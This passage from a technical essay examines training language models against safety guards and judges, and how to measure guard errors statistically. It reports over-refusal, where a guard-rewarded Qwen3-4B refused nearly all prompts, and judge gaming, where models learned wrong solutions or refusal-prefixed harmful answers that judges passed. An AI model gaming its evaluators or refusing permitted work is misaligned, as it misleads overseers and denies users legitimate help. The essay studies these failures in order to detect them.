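Wahi (2026) points out in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* that even a small change in a model's responses can do damage if the guard's weakness is easy to reach. If 1% of a model's responses are harmful ones that the guard scores above everything else, picking the highest-scoring of 100 responses will select one of them 63% of the time. Editing a prompt to raise a score carries the same risk. In one case Wahi describes, a rewritten prompt raised a judge's pass rate from 23.1% to 80.0% by using vocabulary the judge scored highly, but the system's precision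 at identifying defects did not improve.

### Qwen3Guard as the reward

The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* describes an experiment in which the team trained Qwen3-4B, a small general model, with Qwen3Guard supplying the reward. The training prompts were all harmful and came from WildJailbreak, a collection of plain harmful requests and disguised ones. The team had the model answer each prompt eight times and removed prompts whose answers were all safe or all unsafe, since these gave the algorithm nothing to compare. This left 13,700 samples for thinking mode, in which the model writes out its reasoning first, and 6,700 for non-thinking mode.

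The team tried two reward rules. For a prompt x, reasoning t and final answer y, the guard-only rule is

r(x, t, y) = 1 if safe(x, t) and safe(x, y), otherwise 0

So the model earns a point only if Qwen3Guard labels both the reasoning and the answer "safe". A "controversial" label earns nothing. The mixed rule adds W(x, y), a helpfulness score from another model called WorldPM, and applies the first line that fits:

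- r = min(−10, W(x, y)) if the reasoning or the answer is unsafe
- r = min(−5, W(x, y)) if the answer is a refusal
- r = W(x, y) otherwise

For example, if the helpfulness score is 3, a safe answer earns 3, a refusal −5 and an unsafe answer −10. A refusal still scores higher than an unsafe answer, but a safe and helpful answer scores higher than both.

The test set contained 2,000 harmful and 210 harmless prompts, also from WildJailbreak. The table shows the results in percent. Two other models judged safety, and WildGuard also counted the refusals.

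| Mode and reward | Safe, by Qwen3-235B | Safe, by WildGuard | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-thinking, before training | 47.5 | 64.7 | 12.9 |
| Non-thinking, guard-only | 99.7 | 100.0 | 96.6 |
| Non-thinking, mixed | 86.5 | 98.1 | 5.3 |
| Thinking, before training | 43.8 | 59.0 | 6.5 |
| Thinking, guard-only | 99.7 | 100.0 | 95.2 |
| Thinking, mixed | 83.4 | 97.4 | 6.2 |

The guard-only model reached near-perfect safety by refusing almost everything. If the refusal rate covers the whole test set, the non-thinking model refused about 2,135 of the 2,210 prompts, including at least 135 of the 210 harmless ones. Improving the guard's accuracy would not fix this, because refusals are safe and even a perfect guard would have given them the same rewards.

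The change barely showed up on standard tests of ability. In non-thinking mode, the guard-only model's score rose from 19.1 to 19.5 on competition mathematics problems and from 41.7 to 42.0 on graduate-level science questions. A developer who looked only at safety and these two scores would have concluded that the training had worked.

The mixed model's low refusal rate doesn't show how well the model serves people with harmless requests, because the rate covers all the test prompts and about 90% of them are harmful. The rule penalises refusals even for harmful prompts, so the model presumably learned to respond to them with something harmless, such as a lawful alternative.

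### What the two substitute judges establish

The Qwen team didn't evaluate the trained model with Qwen3Guard, because the model might have learned to game it. The mixed reward made the model much safer on both substitute measures, so the gain can't come entirely from tricks that work only on Qwen3Guard.

Qwen3-235B and WildGuard give different estimates of how much harm remains after training. In non-thinking mode, the unsafe share fell from 52.5% to 13.5% according to Qwen3-235B and from 35.3% to 1.9% according to WildGuard. Qwen3-235B may apply a stricter definition of unsafe content, or the trained model may write harmful text that WildGuard misses. Determining which explanation is right would require human labels.

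Neither judge is fully independent of the reward. The team used Qwen models, including an earlier version of Qwen3-235B, to label Qwen3Guard's training data, so the guard may have learned some of that judge's mistakes. WildGuard comes from a different developer, but *When Refusal Looks Safe* (Feng, Zang et al., 2026) found that its training data labels every refusal of a harmful prompt as harmless. WildGuard learned to give too much credit to the wording of a refusal, even when harmful content accompanies it. Qwen3Guard showed the same weakness to a lesser degree. If training on Qwen3Guard had taught the model to exploit this weakness, WildGuard would be poor at detecting it.

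### How quickly a model learns to fool its judge

Gaming is easier to see in mathematics, because a program can check each answer. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking*, trained two small Qwen2.5 models (0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters) on school mathematics problems. The reward came from a judge, a language model that assessed whether each solution was right without seeing the correct answer. Wang tested 12 combinations of trained model and judge for 150 to 250 steps, with 64 solutions per step. A wrong solution that the judge accepts corresponds to a guard's false negative.

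Gaming appeared within 13 to 49 steps on average, depending on the combination. Wang's measure of it compares the share of wrong solutions that the judge accepts, a, with the share at the start, a₀:

h = (a − a₀) / (1 − a₀)

The table uses the first step at which h stayed at 0.3 or more. It covers five of the judges that trained the smaller model.

| Judge | Wrong solutions accepted at the start | Accepted in steps 101–150 | Step when gaming appeared | Accuracy, start to step 150 |
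|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 45% | 99% | 14 | 33% to 9% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 27% | 86% | 17 | 33% to 25% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 27% | 89% | 17 | 33% to 21% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 28% | 76% | 23 | 33% to 30% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 16% | 47% | 49 | 33% to 33% |

The model needed fewer than 1,000 solutions to start fooling the weakest judge in the table. The deceptive solutions looked ordinary. In one that the judge accepted, every step was correct except the last, which added 5, 8 and 28 to get 31.

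Even at its peak, no combination improved accuracy on new problems by more than 4 percentage points on average, although the judges approved a growing share of the solutions. To check whether the training method was the problem, Wang also rewarded correct answers directly. The larger model then improved by 5.4 points, so the judge had held it back. The smaller model showed no clear gain even with this reward, so the judge alone doesn't explain its flat accuracy.

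More accurate judges accepted fewer wrong solutions by the end of training, and the rank correlation between a judge's initial AUROC and the final level of gaming was −0.69. A judge's size predicted gaming less reliably, as the three largest judges in the table show. Twelve combinations were too few to establish whether a judge's accuracy matters more than its advantage over the model it trains.

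The experiment also shows that training moves a model much further than simple selection does. By the time gaming appeared with the 3B judge, the smaller model had moved 5.0 to 7.3 nats from its starting point. Moving the distribution by 5 nats by keeping the best of n responses would require an n of at least about 400.

Wang used small models and left out the common penalty that keeps a model close to its starting point, so a large chatbot trained to satisfy a guard could learn to game it much faster or slower.

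### Testing a safety judge before it becomes the reward

Lee, Moon and colleagues (2026), in *Jev-as-a-Reward*, studied the same problem with safety judges. Their main judge was Jev, a commercial model that returns the probability p that a response is harmful. They propose four checks before and during its use as a reward:

1. Fix the question that the judge answers, and choose a confidence level at which at least 95% of its verdicts on labelled examples are right. For Jev, this was 0.93.
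2. Compare its verdicts with human labels to find out which way it errs. Jev confidently passed 30 of 267 harmful responses and never confidently flagged a harmless one.
3. Train a model with the reward and track the harm that the judge confidently passes, using two other judges to identify harmful responses.
4. Have people label a sample of responses from late in training.

The third check measures the share of harmful responses that Jev confidently passes, and also how many responses per 10,000 to harmful prompts are both harmful and confidently passed. In the main run on Llama 3.1 8B, the second measure fell from 148 to 54 because harmful responses became much rarer. The first rose from 14% to 18%, because training removed the harm Jev could recognise faster than the harm it couldn't. Taken alone, that rise would look like gaming. The second measure fell in all 11 runs that used Jev's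 probability as the reward, though in four of them the fall could have been chance.

The form of the reward made a large difference. When Lee and colleagues replaced the probability with a reward of 1 for p below 0.5 and 0 otherwise, passed harm rose from 2.4% to 3.9% of responses in one run and from 2.0% to 3.7% in the other. The rise did not show up on HarmBench, a standard benchmark, where the attack success rate still fell from 28.7% to about 16.5%. One possible reason for the rise is that all eight responses to a prompt received the same 0-or-1 score 92% of the time, so the model learned only from the few prompts whose responses scored differently, and those differences in reward were large. Qwen's guard-only rule was also 0-or-1, although the Qwen team had removed many of the uninformative prompts in advance. The comparison covers one Llama model, and the rise was statistically clear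 only on health-related prompts.

The team then used WildGuard as the reward. Qwen3Guard, as an outside judge, detected no increase in harmful responses that WildGuard passed. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b detected an increase in both runs, and in one it was statistically significant, from 0.95% to 2.01% of responses. Most of the responses behind the increase began with a refusal and then supplied what the user had asked for. Qwen3Guard labelled only 18 of 310 such responses unsafe. The Qwen experiment reversed the two guards' roles, using Qwen3Guard as the reward and WildGuard as a judge. WildGuard may therefore have missed a similar increase, though no published result shows that it did.

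The human check covered 200 responses from two runs with Jev as the reward. Among those that Jev confidently passed and Qwen3Guard flagged, people considered only 13% harmful, so the outside judges had greatly overstated the problem. Across the whole sample, people labelled 10 responses harmful that Jev had confidently passed, and GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5.5 each caught only one of them. The two annotators often disagreed, and they never agreed that any of these responses was harmful. Much of what the judges miss may be content that people would disagree about.

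### When training on a guard is worthwhile

Training on a guard can prevent harm that a filter would otherwise have to block. If the guard in training applies the same policy as the live filter, the model should rarely write anything that the filter stops, and users should see fewer blocked answers. They may also get something better than a block. OpenAI used a reward of this kind for GPT-5, which Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) describe in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*:

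r = h × s

h is helpfulness and s is compliance with the safety policy, both from 0 to 1. A response that seriously violates the policy gets no reward, however helpful it is, and a safe but useless refusal gets little. The model can therefore do well by giving a general answer without the dangerous details. In a controlled comparison with refusal-based training, this method improved safety on requests that could have a harmless or a harmful purpose, and left it about the same on openly malicious ones. OpenAI used both automated graders and human reviewers.

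The reward has to include helpfulness, or the model may learn to refuse, as Qwen3-4B did. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (Kim and Kumar, 2026) used scores from OpenAI's moderation service as a safety reward, and added harmless prompts and a separate helpfulness reward to prevent this collapse. Lee and colleagues found that adding a helpfulness score on harmless prompts made Llama's answers better than the original model's, while the attack success rate fell from 28.7% to about 2% or 3%. But the added score didn't reliably prevent over-refusal. On a difficult set of harmless prompts that look harmful, Qwen2.5 7B refused 18% before training, then 70% after one training run and 27% after the other.

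The model also learns to avoid harmless text that the guard flags. For example, if the guard flags harmless text in African American English, the model could learn to stop using the dialect, and users would have no blocked answers to report as mistakes.

An operator also gets less protection from a filter that uses the same guard as training. In the two runs with WildGuard as the reward, gpt-oss-120b's labels imply that WildGuard confidently passed about 10% of harmful responses early in training, but 66% and 59% later. By then, the model rarely produced the kinds of harmful responses WildGuard detected, so a WildGuard filter would have caught little of what was left. A different guard, or a limit on what the system can do, would probably add more protection.

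Training on a guard therefore makes most sense when the developer keeps another measure of safety out of training. A reply to the Alignment Forum essay, *when is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, argues that some measures are more useful in training while others are more useful held back, and that what developers leave out of training determines what they can still measure. Human labels are an obvious choice to hold back, but they only work as a separate measure if the developer doesn't keep adjusting the reward until they improve too.

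## How to check a guard that also enforces

Human labels that a developer keeps out of training are also the best check on a live filter. The labeled sample must be random and include responses that the filter allowed, because reviewers who read only flagged items never see what it missed. Every statistical correction for a guard's errors also uses these labels.

### Reading what the filter allowed

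The filter in the earlier example let through 9,360 responses, of which 50 (0.53%) were unsafe. A random sample of 1,000 would contain about five of them. If reviewers find five, the 95% confidence interval for the unsafe share is about 0.16% to 1.16%. The filter's sensitivity could then be from about 80% to 97%, even if the tester knows exactly how many of its flags were correct.

Finding no unsafe responses would not show that there are none. If the true unsafe share is r, the chance that n randomly chosen responses are all safe is

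(1 − r)^n

The chance that a random sample of n responses contains no unsafe ones falls to 5% when the unsafe share r is about 3/n. If a sample of 1,000 contains none, we can therefore be 95% confident only that the share is below about 0.3%, so about 28 of the 9,360 responses could still be unsafe.

Live traffic usually contains less harm, so it needs more labels. In the earlier example of a million live responses, the filter passed 979,120, including 100 unsafe ones. A random sample of 1,000 passed responses would contain no unsafe ones about 90% of the time. Reviewers would need to read about 49,000 to find five, which would take more than 800 hours at a minute each.

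Reviewers also make mistakes, and when harm is this rare, their false alarms can outnumber the real cases. If a reviewer wrongly calls 1% of safe responses unsafe, a sample of 1,000 with five unsafe responses will produce about 10 false alarms. A second reviewer should check everything the first calls unsafe, and some of the rest to look for misses. Untrained reviewers may be no better than a model. The research institute RAND compared automated graders with nonexperts on several datasets, including HarmBench, and in several cases an automated method was at least as accurate.

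### Choosing which responses to label

Testers can learn more from 1,000 labels if they concentrate on responses that are more likely to be unsafe, which the guard's own scores can help identify. In the filter example, 300 responses scored between 0.2 and the threshold of 0.5, including 20 of the 50 unsafe responses that the guard missed. Reviewers could read all 300 and a random 700 of the other 9,060.

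The tester must then weight the results, because each of the 700 represents about 13 responses and each of the 300 represents only itself. If group h contains Nₕ responses and reviewers find uₕ unsafe ones among the nₕ they read, then

estimated unsafe total = Σ (Nₕ / nₕ) × uₕ

Without the weights, the tester would report about 22 unsafe responses in 1,000, or 2.2%, which is four times the true share.

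The table compares four ways to use 1,000 labels on the 9,360 responses. Two of them use the second judges from the earlier example, one whose errors are independent of the filter's and one that shares most of the filter's errors. The standard error is the typical size of the sampling error.

| Responses that people read | Unsafe responses found, on average | Estimated total | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
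| 1,000 at random | 5 | 50 | 20 |
| All 300 near the threshold, 700 others | 22 | 50 | 19 |
| All 231 flagged by the independent judge, 769 others | 45 | 50 | 7 |
| All 48 flagged by the judge with shared errors, 952 others | 14 | 50 | 19 |

Reading more responses near the threshold barely helps here, because 30 of the 50 misses have low scores. If 45 of the 50 had been near the threshold, the standard error would have fallen to about 8. About three fifths of the misses that Singh and colleagues traced through Bluesky's image filter were near the threshold, but an operator can't assume that misses cluster there, because many guards give confident scores even when they are wrong.

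A second judge can safely help choose which responses people read, as long as people also label some responses drawn at random from every group, including those that both models consider harmless. The estimate is then correct on average even if the second judge shares the guard's errors. Such a judge adds little, however, and an independent one is a much better guide.

### The Rogan-Gladen correction

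A tester who knows a judge's error rates can also correct its count directly. If θ is the true unsafe share, the earlier formula for the share of items that a guard flags becomes

measured rate = sensitivity × θ + (1 − specificity) × (1 − θ)

Collecting the terms that contain θ gives

measured rate = θ × (sensitivity + specificity − 1) + (1 − specificity)

and solving for θ gives the correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening:

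true rate = (measured rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Before filtering, the guard in the example flagged 6.4% of the 10,000 responses. With its sensitivity of 0.90 and specificity of 0.98, the correction gives 0.044 / 0.88, or 5.0%, which is the true share.

The next table applies the formula to the 9,360 responses that passed the filter. All three judges have a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.98 on unfiltered responses, but these rates may differ on the responses that passed. Column J gives the formula's denominator, sensitivity + specificity − 1, for the responses that passed.

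| Judge | Flags | Sensitivity after filtering | Specificity after filtering | J | Corrected with old error rates | Corrected with new error rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 231 | 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.53% | 0.53% |
| Shared errors | 48 | 0.20 | 0.996 | 0.20 | −1.7% | 0.53% |
| The filter's own guard | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | −2.3% | No answer |

A negative rate is impossible, so the tester can at least tell that the error rates are wrong. Updating only one of them is more dangerous, because the result can look believable. After filtering, a tester can easily measure the new specificity of 0.996 because safe responses are plentiful, but might keep the old sensitivity of 0.90 because unsafe ones are rare. For the judge with shared errors, the correction then gives about 0.12%, which is less than a quarter of the true rate.

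A guard's results can't be corrected when the same guard did the filtering, because the correction formula becomes zero divided by zero. Measuring the remaining harm requires human labels.

### How uncertain the corrected rate is

A corrected rate has two sources of sampling error, the responses that the judge scored and the labelled responses that the tester used to estimate the judge's accuracy. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give a confidence interval that covers both. With n judged responses, a measured rate m, and human labels on n_safe safe and n_unsafe unsafe responses, the variance is approximately

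[m(1 − m)/n + (1 − θ)² × spec(1 − spec)/n_safe + θ² × sens(1 − sens)/n_unsafe] / J²

Their full method also makes small adjustments for limited samples.

Lee and colleagues also show that an uncorrected count overstates the true rate when that rate is below (1 − spec) / (2 − spec − sens), and understates it above that point. For the guard in the example, that point is about 17%, so its count overstates harm in most live traffic but understates it in a test where half the responses are unsafe.

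When harm is rare, the middle term of the variance matters most, because even a small error in the estimated specificity can be much larger than the true rate. Suppose the independent judge scores a very large body of filtered traffic, with the same error rates and the same 0.53% unsafe share. With 500 labels on safe responses and 500 on unsafe ones, the 95% interval extends about 1.4 points either side of the estimate. With 990 labels on safe responses and 10 on unsafe ones, it extends about 1.0 point. Lee and colleagues automate the split by using a small pilot, for example 10 labels of each kind, to find where further labels would help most.

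Both intervals still include zero. If people labelled 1,000 random responses and ignored the judge, the interval would be only about ±0.45 points. The correction also requires labelled unsafe responses that got past the filter, and finding those by random sampling would already show roughly how common they are. The method is more useful before filtering, where unsafe responses are common enough to find and one set of labels can serve a large test.

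Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, compare this correction with prediction-powered inference, which doesn't need separate estimates of sensitivity and specificity. The tester draws the labelled items at random from the same material and measures how far the judge's count differs from the human count on them. Subtracting that difference from the judge's rate on the rest gives the estimate. A refined version, called PPI++, also chooses how much weight to give the judge:

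estimate = human rate on labelled items + λ × (judge's rate on the rest − judge's rate on labelled items)

If λ is 0, the tester ignores the judge. Chen and colleagues prove that, with large samples, the basic version has lower variance than the Rogan-Gladen correction, and that PPI++ with the best λ is as precise as any method can be for yes-or-no labels under their assumptions.

The table applies their formulas to the same large body of traffic, with 1,000 random human labels and the independent judge.

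| Method | Standard error, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Rogan-Gladen | 0.51 |
| Basic prediction-powered inference | 0.45 |
| Human labels alone | 0.23 |
| PPI++ with the best λ | 0.21 |

The judge contributes very little even with the best method, because about four in five of its flags on this material are false alarms. It helped far more when it was used to choose which responses people read. For the filter's own guard, prediction-powered inference gives an estimate where the Rogan-Gladen correction cannot, but the guard flags nothing in either group, so the estimate is the rate from the human labels alone.

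### One calibration for several systems

Labels cost money, so a tester may want to measure a judge's error rates once and use them for every system. Lee and colleagues show that the Rogan-Gladen correction stays valid when the test material differs from the labelled material, whereas other methods can become biased. This requires that the judge's chance of error depend only on whether the response is truly safe or unsafe. Differences between systems can violate this condition. A filter also violates it when its errors overlap with the judge's, because the unsafe responses it lets through are then unusually hard for the judge to classify.

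For example, suppose 8% of system A's responses and 10% of system B's are unsafe. A judge has a specificity of 0.98 on both, but its sensitivity is 0.90 on A's plain answers and 0.60 on B's stories. It therefore flags 9.0% of A's responses and 7.8% of B's. If the tester corrects both results with the error rates from A, the estimates are 8.0% and 6.6%, so the less safe system appears safer. Correcting B's result with the error rates from B gives the true figure of 10%.

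*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) found such a reversal in real data. Two judges marked the answers that Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B gave to exam questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark. The table shows J for each combination of judge and model, where 1 is a perfect judge and 0 is no better than chance.

| Subject | Judge | J on Gemma 3's answers | J on Qwen 2.5's answers |
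|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Mistral Large | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| Mathematics | Gemma 4 31B | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| Biology | Mistral Large | 0.09 | 0.38 |
| Biology | Gemma 4 31B | 0.18 | 0.53 |

In one subject, a comparison that used shared error rates found a negative difference with high confidence, although the true difference was positive. The judges were marking answers as right or wrong, so the effect could be larger or smaller for guards, but the mechanism is the same because the formula divides any mistake about the error rates by J. When harm is rare, overestimating specificity by one point raises the estimate by about 1.1 points if J is 0.88, and by about 5 points if J is 0.2.

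Fiedler recommends checking that J is high enough for a stable estimate and similar across the systems being compared. The second check requires labels from each system, which removes much of the labeling that a shared calibration would save. Finding no statistically significant difference in J does not prove that sharing is safe, especially when two systems have similar scores. In simulations with a weak judge, the shared correction could be worse than no correction, while PPI++ with separate labels for each system remained fairly reliable.

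### Other ways to check a guard

A separate judge is most valuable when it is a different kind of system from the filter, as Yang's hand-written rules were from the Claude judges. People still need to label some of what both allow, to find out how much their errors overlap.

A hidden test set prevents a developer from tuning the guard to the test prompts. Qwen3Guard's poor results on Young's new prompts suggest that this matters. Hiding the prompts does not reduce the judge's own errors, which were large even in MLCommons' private jailbreak evaluator. A hidden set also becomes less useful if the developer sees a score after every change and keeps the changes that raise it.

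Testing with a lower threshold than the filter uses takes little effort and can help an operator decide whether to move the filter's threshold. But it reveals only borderline misses, so the result is not an estimate of the harm that remains.

Testing the system with and without the filter, as Zhang and colleagues did, shows how much the filter adds to the main model's own refusals. The comparison needs a judge other than the filter's guard. It should also include harmless requests, because a filter that blocked everything would show the largest possible reduction in harm.

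Such a report should also define what counts as a block. In *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol*, Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş (2026) audited their own filter, CASCADE, which can allow a request, deny it or refer it to a person. In one configuration, its false positive rate was 11.70% if referrals counted as positives and 1.51% if only denials did. That configuration referred 68.5% of all traffic to a person, so the lower figure alone doesn't show that it is suitable for live use. Adding a language model to review some requests turned 1,492 referrals into denials without changing the false positive rate or the sensitivity, because both measures counted referrals as well as denials as positives.

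The audit found problems that an overall score would have hidden. About two thirds of the 5,000 test records were texts placed in one of five templates, and the template alone revealed whether a record was harmful or harmless. Placing the same texts in these templates cut the false positive rate from 21.2% to 3.2% and raised detection from 86.0% to 98.0%. Some denials came from a component meant to check outputs, which the test ran on a copy of the input. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş could trace these faults because they kept the decision on every record. An operator needs similar logs, including the guard's version, policy, threshold and input, to establish what a test measured.

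After each guard update, the operator should run the old and new versions on the same stored responses. If the old guard flagged 5% of last month's responses and the new guard flags 3% of this month's, the system may have improved or the guard may have become more lenient. Running the new guard on last month's responses helps distinguish these explanations. If it flags 3% of those as well, the update alone could explain the drop. Where the versions disagree, people can label the stored responses to determine which version is right more often. This check requires the operator to keep the old model, which may be impossible if a provider hosts the guard and replaces or withdraws it.

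Outside testers can use different definitions of harm and different attacks, and they may have less stake in the guard scoring well. Their independence is limited if the company chooses the prompts or provides only flagged traffic. To measure both missed harm and overblocking, they need to draw their own random sample from all the traffic the guard screens, with privacy protections for users.

### Platforms and NIST

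For years, YouTube has had human reviewers check a sample of videos to estimate its violative view rate, the share of views that go to videos that break its rules. For the last quarter of 2020, it reported a rate of 0.16% to 0.18%, or 16 to 18 of every 10,000 views. The rate includes violations that automated systems missed, which a count of removed videos would leave out.

Weighting by views makes sense for video, where one harmful upload may reach a million people. Most chatbot responses have a single reader, so a chatbot operator might instead draw extra samples from topics where one failure could do serious damage, and reweight the results. YouTube's reviewers apply the company's own rules, so the rate leaves out any harms that the rules omit, and the same would be true for a chatbot operator that used this method.

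In January 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) announced a draft of voluntary practices for automated tests in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. The draft covers setting objectives and choosing benchmarks, running the tests, and analysing and reporting the results. NIST considers automated benchmarks particularly useful when time, expertise or money is short, but it says they cannot meet every evaluation objective. The same applies to a guard's score, which takes few resources to produce but is only as useful as its fit to the question the tester wants to answer.

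A related NIST publication, AI 800-3, recommends statistical models that in many cases estimate the uncertainty of benchmark results more precisely than current methods. It demonstrates them with 22 leading language models on three benchmarks that have answer keys, so it does not cover mistakes by a judge. A tester who uses a guard would have to account for the guard's errors separately, as Lee and colleagues do.

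NIST (2025) has also tried a broader approach that relies on people. Its ARIA pilot combined model testing, red teaming and field testing. Expert annotators judged the results, and users reported how they perceived the systems. This costs much more than running a guard over a set of responses, but it can reveal problems that the guard's policy doesn't cover.

### Deciding whether to release a model

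Errors in measuring a filter matter more when a company uses the measurement to decide whether to release a model. In an essay of 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers, because they were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require" (quoted in Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). Amodei (2026) also argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that whether people can misuse a model for cyberattacks or biological weapons depends on its safeguards and on how developers test them.

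Random samples of live traffic are not enough to make such a decision. Serious attempts to build a weapon are so rare that even 49,000 labeled samples might include none, and an unreleased model has no public traffic. The most relevant measure is how often skilled people defeat the whole system when they can see its responses and keep adapting.

If 300 independent attempts to get past the guard all fail, the tester can be 95% confident that the success rate is below about 1% per attempt. But at a rate of 1%, an attacker with 100 independent attempts would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 attempts, all of them failures, and at that rate an attacker with 100 attempts would still have about a 10% chance. Real attempts are not independent, because an attacker who finds a weakness can use it again, so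 testers should also report how much time and skill each success required.

Experts then have to read the responses that got through. NAAIMES (2026), a best-practice document from an international network of government AI institutes, distinguishes propensity evaluations, which measure how likely a system is to behave in a certain way, from human uplift studies, which measure whether it helps people carry out a task better than they could with existing tools. An attack success rate is closer to a propensity measure. Decisions about dangerous misuse also require evidence of uplift, because ten invented recipes that don't work may matter less than one accurate answer to a difficult technical question.

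To decide, the company also needs to know what share of legitimate requests the filter blocks, with separate figures for fields such as biology and computer security. Otherwise it could meet any safety target by making the filter stricter, as happened with almost all biology questions under the early Fable 5 safeguards.

A company should choose the pass mark before it sees the results and hold back some attackers and test cases for the final check. If it improves the classifiers against the same red team until they pass, the final result will partly reflect what the developers learned about that team. Outside evaluators could run the final check. Johnson reports that Anthropic has given organisations including METR, SecureBio and Accenture "employee-like access" to its models. With that access, they could test the main model with and without its filters and read what the filters allow, instead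 of relying on the company's summary.

### When one guard is good enough

Many decisions need much less checking than this. An operator comparing two drafts of a chatbot's instructions can use the same guard that will run the live filter, as long as the responses are unfiltered. Suppose the guard flags 12% of responses under the first draft and 4% under the second, and that its sensitivity is 90% and its specificity 98% on the first draft's responses. If the two drafts were equally unsafe and specificity stayed the same, sensitivity would have to fall to about 20% on the second draft's responses. Such a drop is unlikely if both drafts produce similar writing, so the second draft is probably safer.

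If the guard flags 4.5% of responses for one draft and 4.0% for the other, the drafts could still be equally unsafe if its sensitivity fell from 90% on the first to 72% on the second. When Eiras and colleagues turned responses into stories, the HarmBench classifier's sensitivity fell by 24 points, so an ordinary change of style could produce an error this large. The operator should have people label a sample from each draft or treat the result as a tie.

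A guard can also reasonably be used for triage, sorting thousands of responses so that reviewers read the most suspicious ones first. False alarms then only waste reviewers' time, and misses do little extra damage if reviewers also read a random sample of the rest.

An operator can also use the guard to watch for sudden changes in live traffic. If the guard normally flags 2% of responses and one morning flags 6%, the cause may be a new attack, a faulty update or a popular topic that it misjudges. The operator can tell that this needs investigating without knowing the guard's exact error rates. A steady 2% is less informative, because the guard could be missing more harm than before without the rate changing.
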